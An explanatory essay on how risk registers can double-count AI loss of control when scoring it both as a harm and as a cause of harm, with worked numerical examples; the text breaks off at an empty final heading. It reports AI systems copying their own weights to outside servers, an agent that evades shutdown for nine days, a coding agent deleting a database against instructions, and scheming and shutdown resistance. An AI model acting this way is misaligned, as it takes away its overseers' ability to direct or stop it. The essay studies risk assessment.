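# Double counting in AI severity scales that score loss of control both as a harm and as a cause of harm

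## Risk registers, severity scores and loss of control

A risk register is a table in which an organisation lists what could go wrong, one risk to a row, and rates how bad and how likely each risk is. Several developers of advanced AI now assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. This risk is hard to rate because losing control may be bad in itself and also makes other disasters more likely. An assessor can therefore count the same disaster in two places and arrive at a total that is too high, a fault usually called double counting.

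Suppose that a company runs an AI research agent that plans and carries out experiments with little supervision. The agent copies itself to a server outside the company, and for nine days nobody manages to stop it. The engineers then shut it down and find from the logs that the copy did no damage: nobody was harmed, no other system failed and no money went missing. This example is invented, but the copying has a partial precedent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated, describes a laboratory study in which a model was given the opportunity to copy what researchers presented to it as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and did so, to new servers.

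The company's risk committee now has to rate the severity of the escape from 1 to 5. The operations director says 4. She argues that having a system running for nine days that no one could stop is grave, whatever the system did. The security director also says 4, but because he worries that the copy could have broken into a hospital network or a bank, and that only luck prevented it. The nine days themselves do not much concern him.

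The security director and the operations director gave the same score, but they were answering different questions. He would have given a lower score if the copy had landed on a machine with no connection to anything else, because he would have had little to fear, and a higher one if it had landed inside the control system of a power grid. She would have kept her score the same in either case.

Both directors' views appear in the literature. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies safety engineering to AI, attributes to Francesca Gomez the view that losing control is a harm in its own right, alongside financial loss or loss of life. On that view the harm is psychological and needs preventing whatever else follows. The paper describes the security director's view as more common. On this second view,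 losing control puts a system into a dangerous state, and any harm lies in what happens next. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between losing control of an AI system and losing the things that people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. It observes that writers often imply that the first leads to the second, but do not always make clear how. In the story of the agent, the company lost control of the agent for nine days without any effect on people's food supply.

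### How a register row works

In safety work, a risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, commonly written as severity times likelihood in the shorthand given by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of how far established methods fit the most advanced AI. A register row might describe an agent that escapes and that nobody can stop, give it a severity of 4, a likelihood of 2 and so a combined rating of 8, and then name the person responsible and the plan for reducing the risk. Ziosi and colleagues also want a register to document its scope and assumptions, how the risks were identified, and later changes. Such a note could preserve the two directors' reasons, which the number 4 alone cannot do.

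In this row, the committee has to rate the next escape, which may end badly even though the nine days ended without damage. The earlier outcome therefore does not settle how much damage the register should allow for, and the security director can reasonably bring up the hospital.

The numbers in a row of a risk register are often only ranks, though they look like quantities. On an ordinal scale, level 4 is worse than level 3 and level 3 is worse than level 2, but how much worse is undefined. An invented scale that assigns an amount to each level shows why this matters.

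| Level | Severity (loss in euros) | Likelihood (chance in a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 million | 5% |
| 4 | 10 million | 20% |
| 5 | 100 million | 50% |

Multiplying the levels gives a risk with severity 4 and likelihood 2 the same rating, 8, as a risk with severity 2 and likelihood 4. In money, the first has an expected loss of €100,000 a year and the second €20,000. Adding levels produces a larger error. Two losses of level 2 cost €200,000 together, but their levels add up to 4, and level 4 stands for €10 million, fifty times as much. People can meaningfully add up euros, deaths or days in hospital, but they can't do the same with levels until someone has fixed what each level is worth. This matters for loss of control because the obvious way to take account of both directors' reasons is to give each reason a score and add the two.

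Regulators have not required either kind of number. Developers who follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules for meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, are expected to estimate the probability and severity of harm for every risk it covers. The European Commission describes the part on the gravest risks as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the acceptable formats range from a single word ("moderate", "critical"), through a pair of words for probability and impact, to a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. Using euros would correct the arithmetic, but the operations director would have nothing to enter, because the nine days caused no damage that anyone could price.

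Double counting matters because organisations use risk ratings to decide where to put money and staff. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare unlike risks or divide up resources. This is a problem for loss of control in particular, because there are no relevant historical data from which to estimate it.

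Ratings also affect what is allowed to go ahead. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers who sign the EU Code commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Even where the risk is real, then, an inflated rating can draw engineers away from another danger that needed them more, or hold back a model that was safe enough to release.

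### Two definitions of loss of control

Raters need to know what counts as loss of control before they can score it, and the two most widely negotiated definitions differ on this. The EU Code covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording does not require the loss to last or to hurt anyone.

Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition. In their glossary, loss of control means that one or more AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and that people have "no clear path to regaining control", the same wording as in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 chapter on loss of control, regaining control has to be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had compared the older wording with the EU definition and found it unclear whether the older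 wording covered cases where recovery is extremely difficult and costly but still possible. The 2026 chapter's definition includes such cases, though the glossary is still unclear about them.

Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the EU definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the stricter definition, because regaining control was simple.

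The runaway research agent easily meets the EU definition, since its owners could not shut it down for nine days. Whether it meets the stricter one depends on facts that the story leaves out. If the owner of the outside server could have shut it down at any time but took nine days to respond, the agent was never beyond everyone's control. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to somebody, so one party can lose it while another keeps it. If nobody could have shut the agent down until the engineers stumbled on a way in at the last moment, there was no clear path to regaining control for most of the nine days, and the glossary's wording seems to fit. The chapter's wording still may not, because recovery turned out to be possible and may have taken little effort.

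The choice of definition affects the score as well as the list of cases. Some of the other definitions that Stix and colleagues collect include the disaster as well as the loss of control. A report on emergency preparedness from the research organisation RAND describes human oversight failing and "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, describes systems outside anyone's control as "posing catastrophic and existential risks". An assessor using such wording can hardly score the loss of control without also scoring the catastrophe. The EU wording covers only the lost ability, which at least leaves room to ask how bad that loss is by itself.

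It does not answer the question, though, and neither do the Code's rules on reporting incidents. Under those rules, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces them, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model's removal of its own weights from secure storage. The developer has separate duties to report a death within ten days and serious harm to property within fifteen. The operations director could take the separate duty to report a breach as proof that an escape matters even when nothing else happens. The security director could reply that a regulator wants early warning of an escape because of what might follow, and that a short deadline reflects urgency rather than severity.

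### The parts of a severity score

Three terms help to separate the directors' two reasons. Downstream damage is the deaths, injuries, economic loss and other harm that losing control makes more likely, as distinct from the loss of control itself. The intrinsic part of a severity score, which the operations director had in mind, is how bad it is to lose control if the downstream damage stays the same. The consequence part, which concerned the security director, is how much more likely losing control makes the downstream damage, weighted by how bad that damage would be.

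Safety engineers use the word "hazard" for something that matters because of what it can lead to. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, analysts first list losses, the real-world outcomes they want to prevent, and then hazards, the states of the system that can lead to those losses. A lorry with failed brakes is a hazard even on an empty road, but it causes a loss only under other conditions, such as on a hill with traffic. (Bengio and colleagues use "hazard" differently, for any event or activity that could cause harm.) An endpoint, by contrast, is an outcome that a register scores for its own sake. The security director treats losing control of the agent purely as a hazard, while the operations director treats it as an endpoint.

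A register can score loss of control both as a harm and as a cause of harm, as long as the first score leaves out the downstream damage that the second covers. That condition is easy to break, because people who imagine an AI system that nobody can stop tend to imagine the damage it could do as well, such as to a hospital or the power grid. If an operations director rates loss of control a 4 partly because she fears a disaster it could cause, and the register then adds a score for that disaster, the same harm raises the total twice. Loss of control will then rank above risks that are just as serious, and it will take money and attention that should have gone to them.

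## How current AI severity scales record loss of control

A published severity scale may have no category for the nine-day escape. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the harm done in a public database of AI incidents, has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. None of the categories is loss of control. Ten follow an older taxonomy, and the three new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the escape would probably be rated negligible in every category, unless it distressed the company's staff enough to count as psychological harm. Loss of control is also absent from the ten areas of harm in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts.

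Scales like these record only damage, so they cannot count a disaster twice by also scoring the loss of control. But they satisfy neither director. They have no category for the operations director's objection, and the security director's hospital came to no harm, so a rating of what actually happened leaves it out. Other scales include loss of control, and they differ on the point that divides the two directors.

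### Loss of control as a separate harm

In October 2025, Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human published a post called *We need a harm severity impact scale for loss of control*. Barrett and colleagues found in this post the view that losing control is itself a harm, and so an endpoint.

In a talk earlier that year, *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities*, Gomez (2025) set out a procedure for deciding which safeguards an AI system needs. The analyst identifies hazards, assesses how harmful their effects could be, sets the level of risk that the organisation will tolerate, and writes scenarios in which hazards combine to produce a bad outcome. Where existing safeguards fall short, the analyst works out how effective a new one has to be. If an organisation follows these steps with a scale that has entries only for deaths and euros, it can't set a tolerance for loss of control, so an escape that is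 likely to stay harmless will never justify a safeguard.

The rival view treats loss of control only as a hazard. Barrett and colleagues' summary of this view adds the condition that people's well-being depends on the system working correctly. How serious a loss of control is then varies with what the system runs.

The safety-engineering method that Barrett and colleagues use allows both views. It defines a loss as any harm, damage or cost that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, and its examples include a leak of sensitive information as well as deaths and damaged property. If the company's stakeholders find it unacceptable to have an agent that nobody can stop, they can list that as a loss. The same agent is also a hazard because it could lead to some other loss, so an analyst could put it on both lists without breaking a rule. This causes double counting only when someone gives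 each entry a severity score.

Gomez's reading of the harm as psychological makes damage harder to keep out of the score. Much of the distress the company's staff would feel during the nine days would come from worrying about what the copy might be doing. That distress is real even if the copy does nothing, and an assessor can fairly count it. But it grows with the danger they imagine, so an assessor's rating of how bad the nine days were for them will partly reflect the damage they feared to the hospital.

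### Severity as the cost of what follows

Stix and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, treating loss of control purely as a cause. They define a loss-of-control scenario as a bad outcome that results from losing control, and its severity depends on how many people the outcome affects and how badly.

Stix and colleagues developed their scale by reviewing 130 works on the future of AI. Forty scenarios in these works fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and 12 of those were concrete enough to put a cost on the outcome. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people. They used existing cost estimates for half of the 12 and made their own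 rough calculations for the other half.

They then plotted the 12 scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Persistence is how hard it would be to interrupt the harm once it had begun. It has two components: how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing further damage, and how hard it is to halt the damaging process the system has already set off. If an AI system released a pathogen and engineers then switched the system off, the scenario would score low on the first component and high on the second.

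Persistence is the part of the *Playbook* that comes closest to measuring loss of control itself, because its first component is about whether anyone can stop the system. The plot does not measure it separately, however. Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a stand-in for both axes, on the grounds that disasters which last longer cost more, as blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises do. Since few of the scenarios say much about persistence, they use the same cost estimate for each axis. They convert it into a score from 0 to 100 with one formula:

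score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, the figure used for extinction, scores 100. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. Each scenario's severity and persistence scores are equal because both are calculated from the same cost with the same formula. The plot's two axes therefore show the same measurement, and all the points must lie on a diagonal line.

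Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect proxy and that severity and persistence will not always match, though they think the two are close enough for the scenarios they plotted. That may be right for catastrophes, but it fails for an event like the nine-day escape. Suppose that catching the copy took $100,000 worth of engineers' time. The escape would then score 34 on both axes. So would an incident in which an agent ruined $100,000 worth of data in one minute and stopped when told to. The scores would be identical even though only the first company was unable to stop its agent for nine days. Stix and colleagues suggest several alternatives for later work, including a measure based on people's well-being, which might at least reflect the distress of the first company's staff.

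An event's cost also determines whether it counts as loss of control. Stix and colleagues divide events into three degrees. The lowest, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain, up to a cost of about $1.4 billion. They took that threshold from a 2011 American government assessment, in which a cyberattack on data became a national-level event at $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that writers do not generally mean such small events when they speak of loss of control. They classify as a deviation a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator was told only to find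 the cheapest option but bought it without asking, and the escape would belong in that degree too.

A risk register that borrows these categories counts harm as part of loss of control. Although the name "bounded loss of control" mentions only control, an event qualifies only if it does, or is expected to do, great damage. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues class as bounded, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. A severity score for that scenario already includes the harm to hospitals. If the register also has a row for attacks on hospitals, the two rows overlap before the assessor scores either one.

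Two other features of the *Playbook* make the intrinsic part harder to see. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, although it is the outcome people are most likely to call bad even if nobody dies. They also observe that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, and that the resulting harm may not have appeared yet. Until it does, an assessor who scores severity by the damage caused must either forecast that damage or record almost nothing.

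### Levels that join failed control to damage

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a single set of warning levels, from 0 to 5, for both control and damage. The report, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrows a method from intelligence work in which analysts watch for signs of an approaching threat. It lists seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, and scheming, which means pursuing goals covertly while appearing to comply.

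At level 0 nobody has observed any of the signs. At level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. At level 4 incidents are widespread, several signs occur together, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm has occurred. At level 5, labelled "emergency", control mechanisms have failed, attempts at correction do not work, and people, the economy and national security are suffering large-scale harm.

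The table joins the three conditions with "and", so a complete failure of control without large-scale harm does not satisfy them. Level 5 also covers an AI system that has successfully pursued misaligned goals on its own, but only if there are "cascading effects across interconnected systems or critical infrastructure". The report's summary shortens the conditions and separates them only with semicolons, so someone who reads only the summary could reasonably think that any one of them is enough.

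Suppose the engineers had never found the escaped copy, and it was still running on a server nobody could reach, doing nothing. Control over the copy would be lost permanently, but the case would not reach level 5 because the copy had done no damage. It might reach level 4, which can also be met without harm if systems can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms. If the copy then brought down a power grid, the level would rise to 5. In this example, the step from level 4 to level 5 depends entirely on damage, while the levels below 5 depend on how the system behaved and how often.

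A note in the table describes a different threshold, beyond which systems "cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". This threshold concerns only control, and the lost copy could meet it on the first day. A scale built on it would have recorded loss of control as an endpoint.

The levels also partly reflect frequency, which causes trouble in a register. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues head the column "Severity Level", but they based the levels partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels and the American military's DEFCON readiness scale, which indicate how alert people should be. Levels 1 to 3 differ mainly in how often and how widely the signs appear. An assessor who used these levels as severities and multiplied them by likelihood, as registers usually do, would count frequency twice, in addition to any double counting of damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not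 propose this use, and they take no position on which level the world has reached.

### Grades for misaligned behaviour

In 2026 OpenAI published some results from the severity grades it applies to its own models' behaviour. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reserves the highest grade for rare and serious forms of misalignment, such as coherent scheming. In five months of internal use, no real conversation reached that grade. About 1,000 reached a moderate grade, many because staff were deliberately provoking the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a later result from a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

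The top grade depends on the model's behavior, not on the consequences. A model that schemed and failed could receive it even if nobody lost any money. The nine-day escape might get a high grade if the logs showed that the agent had planned it and hidden the plan, and a lower one if the agent had copied itself because it confused file paths, even though the company would have been without control for nine days in either case.

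Such a grade therefore rates something that comes before loss of control. Scheming can lead people to lose control of a system, but a model can also scheme inside a secure test environment while its developers remain in full control. The published description does not make clear why scheming ranks highest. The operations director could say that a model which deceives its overseers has already damaged their control, and the security director that such a model is the most likely to do something terrible later.

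OpenAI also groups harms with failures of control. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra gives unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls as examples of misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Data loss is a harm, while excessive access and circumvention of controls are failures of control that may do no damage. An unauthorised transaction can be both, since the user did not direct it and loses money. These examples come from a separate set of tests and are not severity grades. Still, a company that built a severity scale from them would have to decide whether deleting a folder was worse than getting round a permission check, and the answer would depend on whether it was grading damage or loss of control.

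### Loss of control as both cause and outcome

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed of these scales. It adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace in which analysts trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each is. The scale has six severity levels, and its clearest thresholds are numbers of deaths.

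| Level | Label | Deaths, at least | Example of comparable severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | The 9/11 attacks |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The thresholds from level 2 upwards are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, 21 × 34, 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. The steps therefore get larger towards the top. Moving from level 2 to level 3 multiplies the deaths by about 35, and moving from level 5 to level 6 by about 140. An assessor who raises a scenario by one level because the idea of losing control is frightening makes a very large adjustment, which is larger still if the scenario was already severe.

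Other rows cover money, geopolitical effects, the economy, jobs, the environment and social disruption, but none covers control. Wisakanto and colleagues set the death thresholds first and then looked for equivalents in the other rows, so to add a row for control, an assessor would have to say how many deaths a given loss of control equals. The operations director gave a 4 without answering that question.

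Loss of control still enters the assessment in two ways. Wisakanto and colleagues sort risks by where they start and where they end. A chain of events starts from an aspect of the AI system, such as a capability, a field of knowledge or a form of access to the outside world. It ends in an "impact domain", such as people's bodies, their privacy or the institutions of society. The researchers mention loss-of-control risks together with hazards that originate in the system, which places loss of control at the start of the chain, as a cause.

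Their worked examples for each severity level are less consistent. For an AI system's reasoning ability, one level 4 example is a system that advances faster than people can oversee and causes devastating cyberattacks worldwide before anyone shuts it down. Here weakened control is the cause and the attacks are the harm. One level 6 example is a system that creates new weapons of mass destruction. Another is a system that can "robustly disempower humanity", with no mention of deaths. In that example loss of control is the outcome, and it has the same severity level as killing half a billion people. Similarly, in the severity table's row for economic damage, level 6 covers either the collapse of the global economy or AI capturing nearly all of its value.

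The same loss of control could therefore appear in an assessment once as disempowerment and again as the cause of a massacre. Whether that inflates the result depends on how the scores are combined. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors give each scenario a severity level and a likelihood level, and a table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several scenarios concern the same group of features of the AI system, assessors carry forward only the highest risk level. The overall figure in the final report card is also the highest risk level rather than a sum.

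In an example with invented likelihoods, assessors give an AI system a 1 in 50,000 chance of disempowering humanity (severity level 6) and a 1 in 500 chance of causing the worldwide cyberattacks (severity level 4). The table assigns the first scenario a risk level of 7 and the second a 6. The report card shows the higher level, 7. Adding the two levels would give 13, but the scale stops at 9.

Taking the highest figure avoids adding the scores together, but it does not correct a score that was too high to begin with. Suppose that the chance of losing control of a system is 1 in 500, and that one such loss in a hundred leads to half a billion deaths. The chance of the deaths is then 1 in 50,000, which at severity level 6 gives a risk level of 7. An assessor who has those deaths in mind may give level 6 to the loss of control itself and pair it with the likelihood of 1 in 500. That gives a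 risk level of 8, which is kept because it is the higher figure. Wisakanto and colleagues guard against this by asking for the likelihood of an outcome at the stated severity, not just of the event that sets it off. This works well for deaths but less well for disempowerment, which they place at level 6 in their examples without saying how much of that rating depends on the deaths that might follow.

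The framework also produces a matrix that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, to show where the assessors looked and where the risks cluster. If two scenarios describe the same loss of control, one as an outcome and the other as a cause, the matrix counts both. The categories overlap by design, since Wisakanto and colleagues wanted broad coverage more than neat boundaries. A manager who judged the danger by the number of entries in the matrix would count some of it twice, even though the report card avoids this error.

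### Where the same damage can count twice

Double counting requires two scores that include the same damage and a rule that lets both raise the total. Gomez's proposal carries the most immediate risk because it scores loss of control separately from deaths and financial losses, and people may be tempted to add up harms that a register lists side by side. Barrett and colleagues report no rule for combining the entries. Interpreting the harm as psychological also makes it hard for assessors to keep deaths and financial losses out of the control score.

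The *Playbook* also has two scores, and in its plot both include exactly the same damage. Stix and colleagues never combine them, so they do not double count. A register that adopted both axes and added the scores would double count. The scenario that costs $30 billion would get 71 for severity and 71 for persistence, or 142 in total, and would outrank a human extinction scored only once, at 100, in another row of the register.

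In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, double counting is a risk only if readers add up the scenarios in the matrix. In the report card, it can happen within a single score if the scorer raises that score for fear of later deaths.

The warning levels and OpenAI's grades each combine failed controls and damage into a single grade. They count nothing twice, because they add nothing to that grade, but nobody can separate the two parts afterwards. A reader cannot tell from level 5 how much of the emergency lies in the failed controls and how much in the damage, just as the number 4 gave no sign that the two directors disagreed. Double counting would occur if a company copied level 5 into its register as the severity of losing control and then gave the collapse of the power grid its own row.

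## When two scores for one control loss inflate severity

How much a register overstates the risk in such a case depends on how much of the feared damage the assessor has already included in the score for loss of control. Calculating the overstatement means adding scores, which doesn't work with levels from 1 to 5. Suppose the committee rating the runaway research agent instead scores severity in units of €10,000. All figures for the agent below are invented.

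### The size of the error

To keep the sums short, let the only downstream damage be an outage in a hospital network that costs €10 million, or 1,000 units. This severity is d. If the company keeps control of its agent, the chance of an outage over the next year is 2%, because criminals may attack the hospitals anyway. This probability is p0. If the agent escapes, the chance rises to 10%, which is p1. These figures give the consequence part, c:

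c = (p1 − p0) × d = (0.10 − 0.02) × 1,000 = 80

Suppose the intrinsic part, v, is 10 units, or €100,000. The correct severity of an escape, if one happens, is then v + c = 90 units. A register would then multiply this by the likelihood of an escape, but that step scales a correct total and an inflated one by the same factor.

The trouble starts with the question that the committee puts to its assessors. "How bad is losing control?" does not tell anyone to leave the hospitals out. An assessor who has them in mind will give a score, s, that contains the intrinsic part and some share of the consequence part. That share is the contamination, λ (the Greek letter lambda):

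s = v + λc

The committee mistakes s for the intrinsic part and adds c to it. The total is v + λc + c, which is too high by λc.

| Contamination (λ) | Score for losing control (s) | Consequence part (c) | Total in the register | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 130 | 40 |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 170 | 80 |

For the security director, v is 0, so the correct total for the escape is 80. If he answers the committee's question with the full 80 and the committee then adds the consequence part, the register shows 160, exactly double. The total can't more than double as long as λ is no more than 1. The error is largest for control losses that people fear mainly for their consequences, and it shrinks as the consequence part becomes smaller relative to the intrinsic part. If a copy lands on an isolated machine, c is close to zero, so even complete contamination adds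 almost nothing.

An error of this size can change the order of the rows. Suppose another row covers a cyberattack on the company's customers by criminals who use none of its AI systems. The cyberattack is as likely as the escape and has a severity of 120, so it should rank above the escape, whose correct severity is 90. At λ = 0.5, the escape scores 130 and moves above the cyberattack, so the company would spend first on the lesser risk. The order changes once λ passes 0.375.

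A score of 90 for losing control is right as a measure of how bad an escape is overall, and a register that recorded only that score would be correct. Adding the 80 is a mistake because the 90 already includes it.

Some descriptions of loss of control would produce a far larger error if a committee copied them into the control column. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines severity as how bad the consequences of a harmful event would be, and describes loss of control as a risk whose severity "could go as far as human extinction". This works as a single score, but it measures the worst outcome without allowing for the chance that it never happens. An assessor who scored the hospital outage this way would enter the full 1,000 units instead of 80, and so answer 1,010. Adding the consequence part would bring the total to 1,090, about twelve times the correct figure.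 The formula still works with λ at 12.5, but λ can no longer be read as a share because it is above 1.

### When both scores are legitimate

If λ is 0, the assessor gives 10 for losing control, the committee adds 80 for the danger to the hospitals, and the total of 90 is right.

Decision analysts reached the same condition in other fields. Keeney (2013), in *Identifying, prioritizing, and using multiple objectives*, imagines an environmental agency that wants to protect bears in a remote area. It could score its options by the hectares of bear habitat they preserve and also by the number of bears. Habitat matters partly because it leads to more bears, so using both scores may count the bears twice. Keeney accepts both if the habitat also shelters other animals and plants, provided that the habitat score covers only those and is not raised for the sake of the bears. In the register, loss of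 control corresponds to the habitat and the hospitals correspond to the bears, so Keeney's proviso means that λ equals 0.

Another way to get the total right is to leave the overlap out of the consequence score. Keeney also describes how American Express rated prospective customers on several objectives, including short-term profit and market share. A larger share helps the company negotiate better terms with the businesses that accept its cards, which also raises short-term profit. The company counted that extra profit under market share and left it out of the profit score. A risk committee could likewise accept a control score of 50, of which 40 is fear for the hospitals, and enter only the remaining 40 as the consequence part. The sum would again be 90. But the committee would have to know that λ is 0.5, which it can't work out from the score of 50 alone.

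Someone might still maintain that scoring loss of control both ways is always double counting. The argument needs three premises:

- The consequence score includes the downstream damage.
- The score for losing control includes the same damage.
- Adding two scores that include the same damage counts it twice.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The premise about the consequence score is true by definition, and the one about adding is true by arithmetic. The premise about the control score fails because it is true for only some assessors. The security director's control score includes the hospitals, but the operations director's does not.

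A defender of the argument could reply that losing control is bad only because of its consequences. This is close to the view that Barrett and colleagues describe as the more common one, but the premise would still be false. Someone who holds this view and understands that the control column is only for the intrinsic part will enter 0, giving a total of 0 + 80, which is correct on that view. The column is useless to them, and any score above 0 in it is a mistake, but having the column does not by itself count anything twice.

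Another reply is that the two scores will rise and fall together. An agent with access to many machines is harder to stop and can also do more damage, so it would score high on both, and the scores may seem to measure the same thing. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for British government departments, answers a similar suspicion using the example of a drug company choosing which new compounds to develop. The company might score each compound on commercial value and on unmet medical need. These criteria appear to overlap, because a treatment for a serious and widespread disease would sell well.

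In their manual, Dodgson and colleagues propose a test using two compounds that are identical, including in cost and future earnings, except that one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it must value meeting the need for some reason besides the money, such as a corporate mission to extend human life or a reputation that attracts good scientists. Scores on the two criteria will still be correlated, but they measure separate things. Dodgson and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge whether two criteria double count without knowing what the organisation values. For the same reason, an outsider cannot infer an error from high scores in both columns of the company's register.

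The last possible defence is that assessors cannot keep the damage out of their minds. This is an empirical claim about people, and it supports only the weaker conclusion that λ is often above 0 in practice. It may be a good reason to distrust a particular set of scores, but it does not make every pair of scores illegitimate.

### Other errors that raise the total

A total can be too high even when the control score is correctly set at 10, for example if someone multiplies the damage by p1 instead of by the rise in probability, p1 − p0. The consequence part then becomes 0.10 × 1,000, or 100, and the total 110. The extra 20 units are outages that criminals would have caused whether or not the agent escaped. The mistake matters most when losing control has little effect on the chance of an outage. If the copy sits on a machine with no connections, that chance stays at 2%, the consequence part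 is 0 and the correct severity is 10. A committee that used p1 alone would record 30, three times the correct figure. This is false attribution rather than double counting, because each harm appears only once within the row. It becomes double counting if the register also has a row for criminal attacks on hospitals and someone adds the rows.

Counting one outcome under two names is a different error. Suppose the register has one column for harm to patients and another for disruption of essential services, and the committee enters the full harm from the hospital outage in both. The total is 10 + 80 + 80, or 170. A fully contaminated control score gives the same total, so the total doesn't show which error the committee made. The two errors also need different remedies. Asking the assessor to reconsider the control score would not help here, because the mistake is in the damage columns.

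Health researchers have found this error in models that committees use to compare treatments. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, a review of scoring models for drugs against rare diseases, cites one model with separate criteria for clinical effectiveness, health benefits and cost-effectiveness, so a drug that works well gains under all three. Dodgson and colleagues give an example from transport, where appraisals of new schemes sometimes list both the number of accidents prevented and the money saved by preventing them. They accept that decision-makers may want to see both figures, but ask analysts to remove the duplication before anyone uses the figures to choose between schemes.

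A model for choosing measures against Lyme disease is a closer parallel to loss of control, because its overlapping criteria lie along a chain of causes. *Adaptation and Evaluation of a Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Model* reports that the model gave separate scores for reducing the risk from the ticks that carry the disease, reducing the number of cases, and reducing the number of serious cases, in which the disease spreads through the body. The researchers concede that this may have inflated the importance of effectiveness in the final ranking. They also warn against simply deleting overlapping criteria, since a model's users may reject it if something they care about is missing. The operations director might object to a register without its control column for the same reason.

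The remaining error comes from adding the rows. Suppose the chance of an escape in the coming year is 10%. The row for loss of control then has an expected severity of 0.1 × 90, or 9. The hospital outage has its own row. Its probability is 2% without an escape and 10% with one, or 2.8% overall, so its expected severity is 28. Each row correctly measures the benefit of prevention. Preventing every escape would reduce expected severity by 9, and preventing every outage would reduce it by 28. Adding the rows gives 37, but preventing both would reduce expected severity by only 29, because 8 of the 9 units in the control row come from outages that the hospital row already covers.

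The two rows can therefore both appear in a ranking without either being wrong, and double counting begins only when someone adds their scores together. Such overlaps are common in published lists of AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report how 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. One row covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities and another covers weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

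The row for competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, overlaps with other rows much as loss of control does. It is described as making developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so much of its severity must come from the harm those systems do. It nevertheless shares the highest average severity in the survey, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and 16.6% from competitive dynamics, if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Adding the two percentages would be wrong, because a single catastrophe could come from a dangerous system that a developer released to win a race. Saeri and colleagues compare the risks without adding them up.

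### Whether the parts have a common unit

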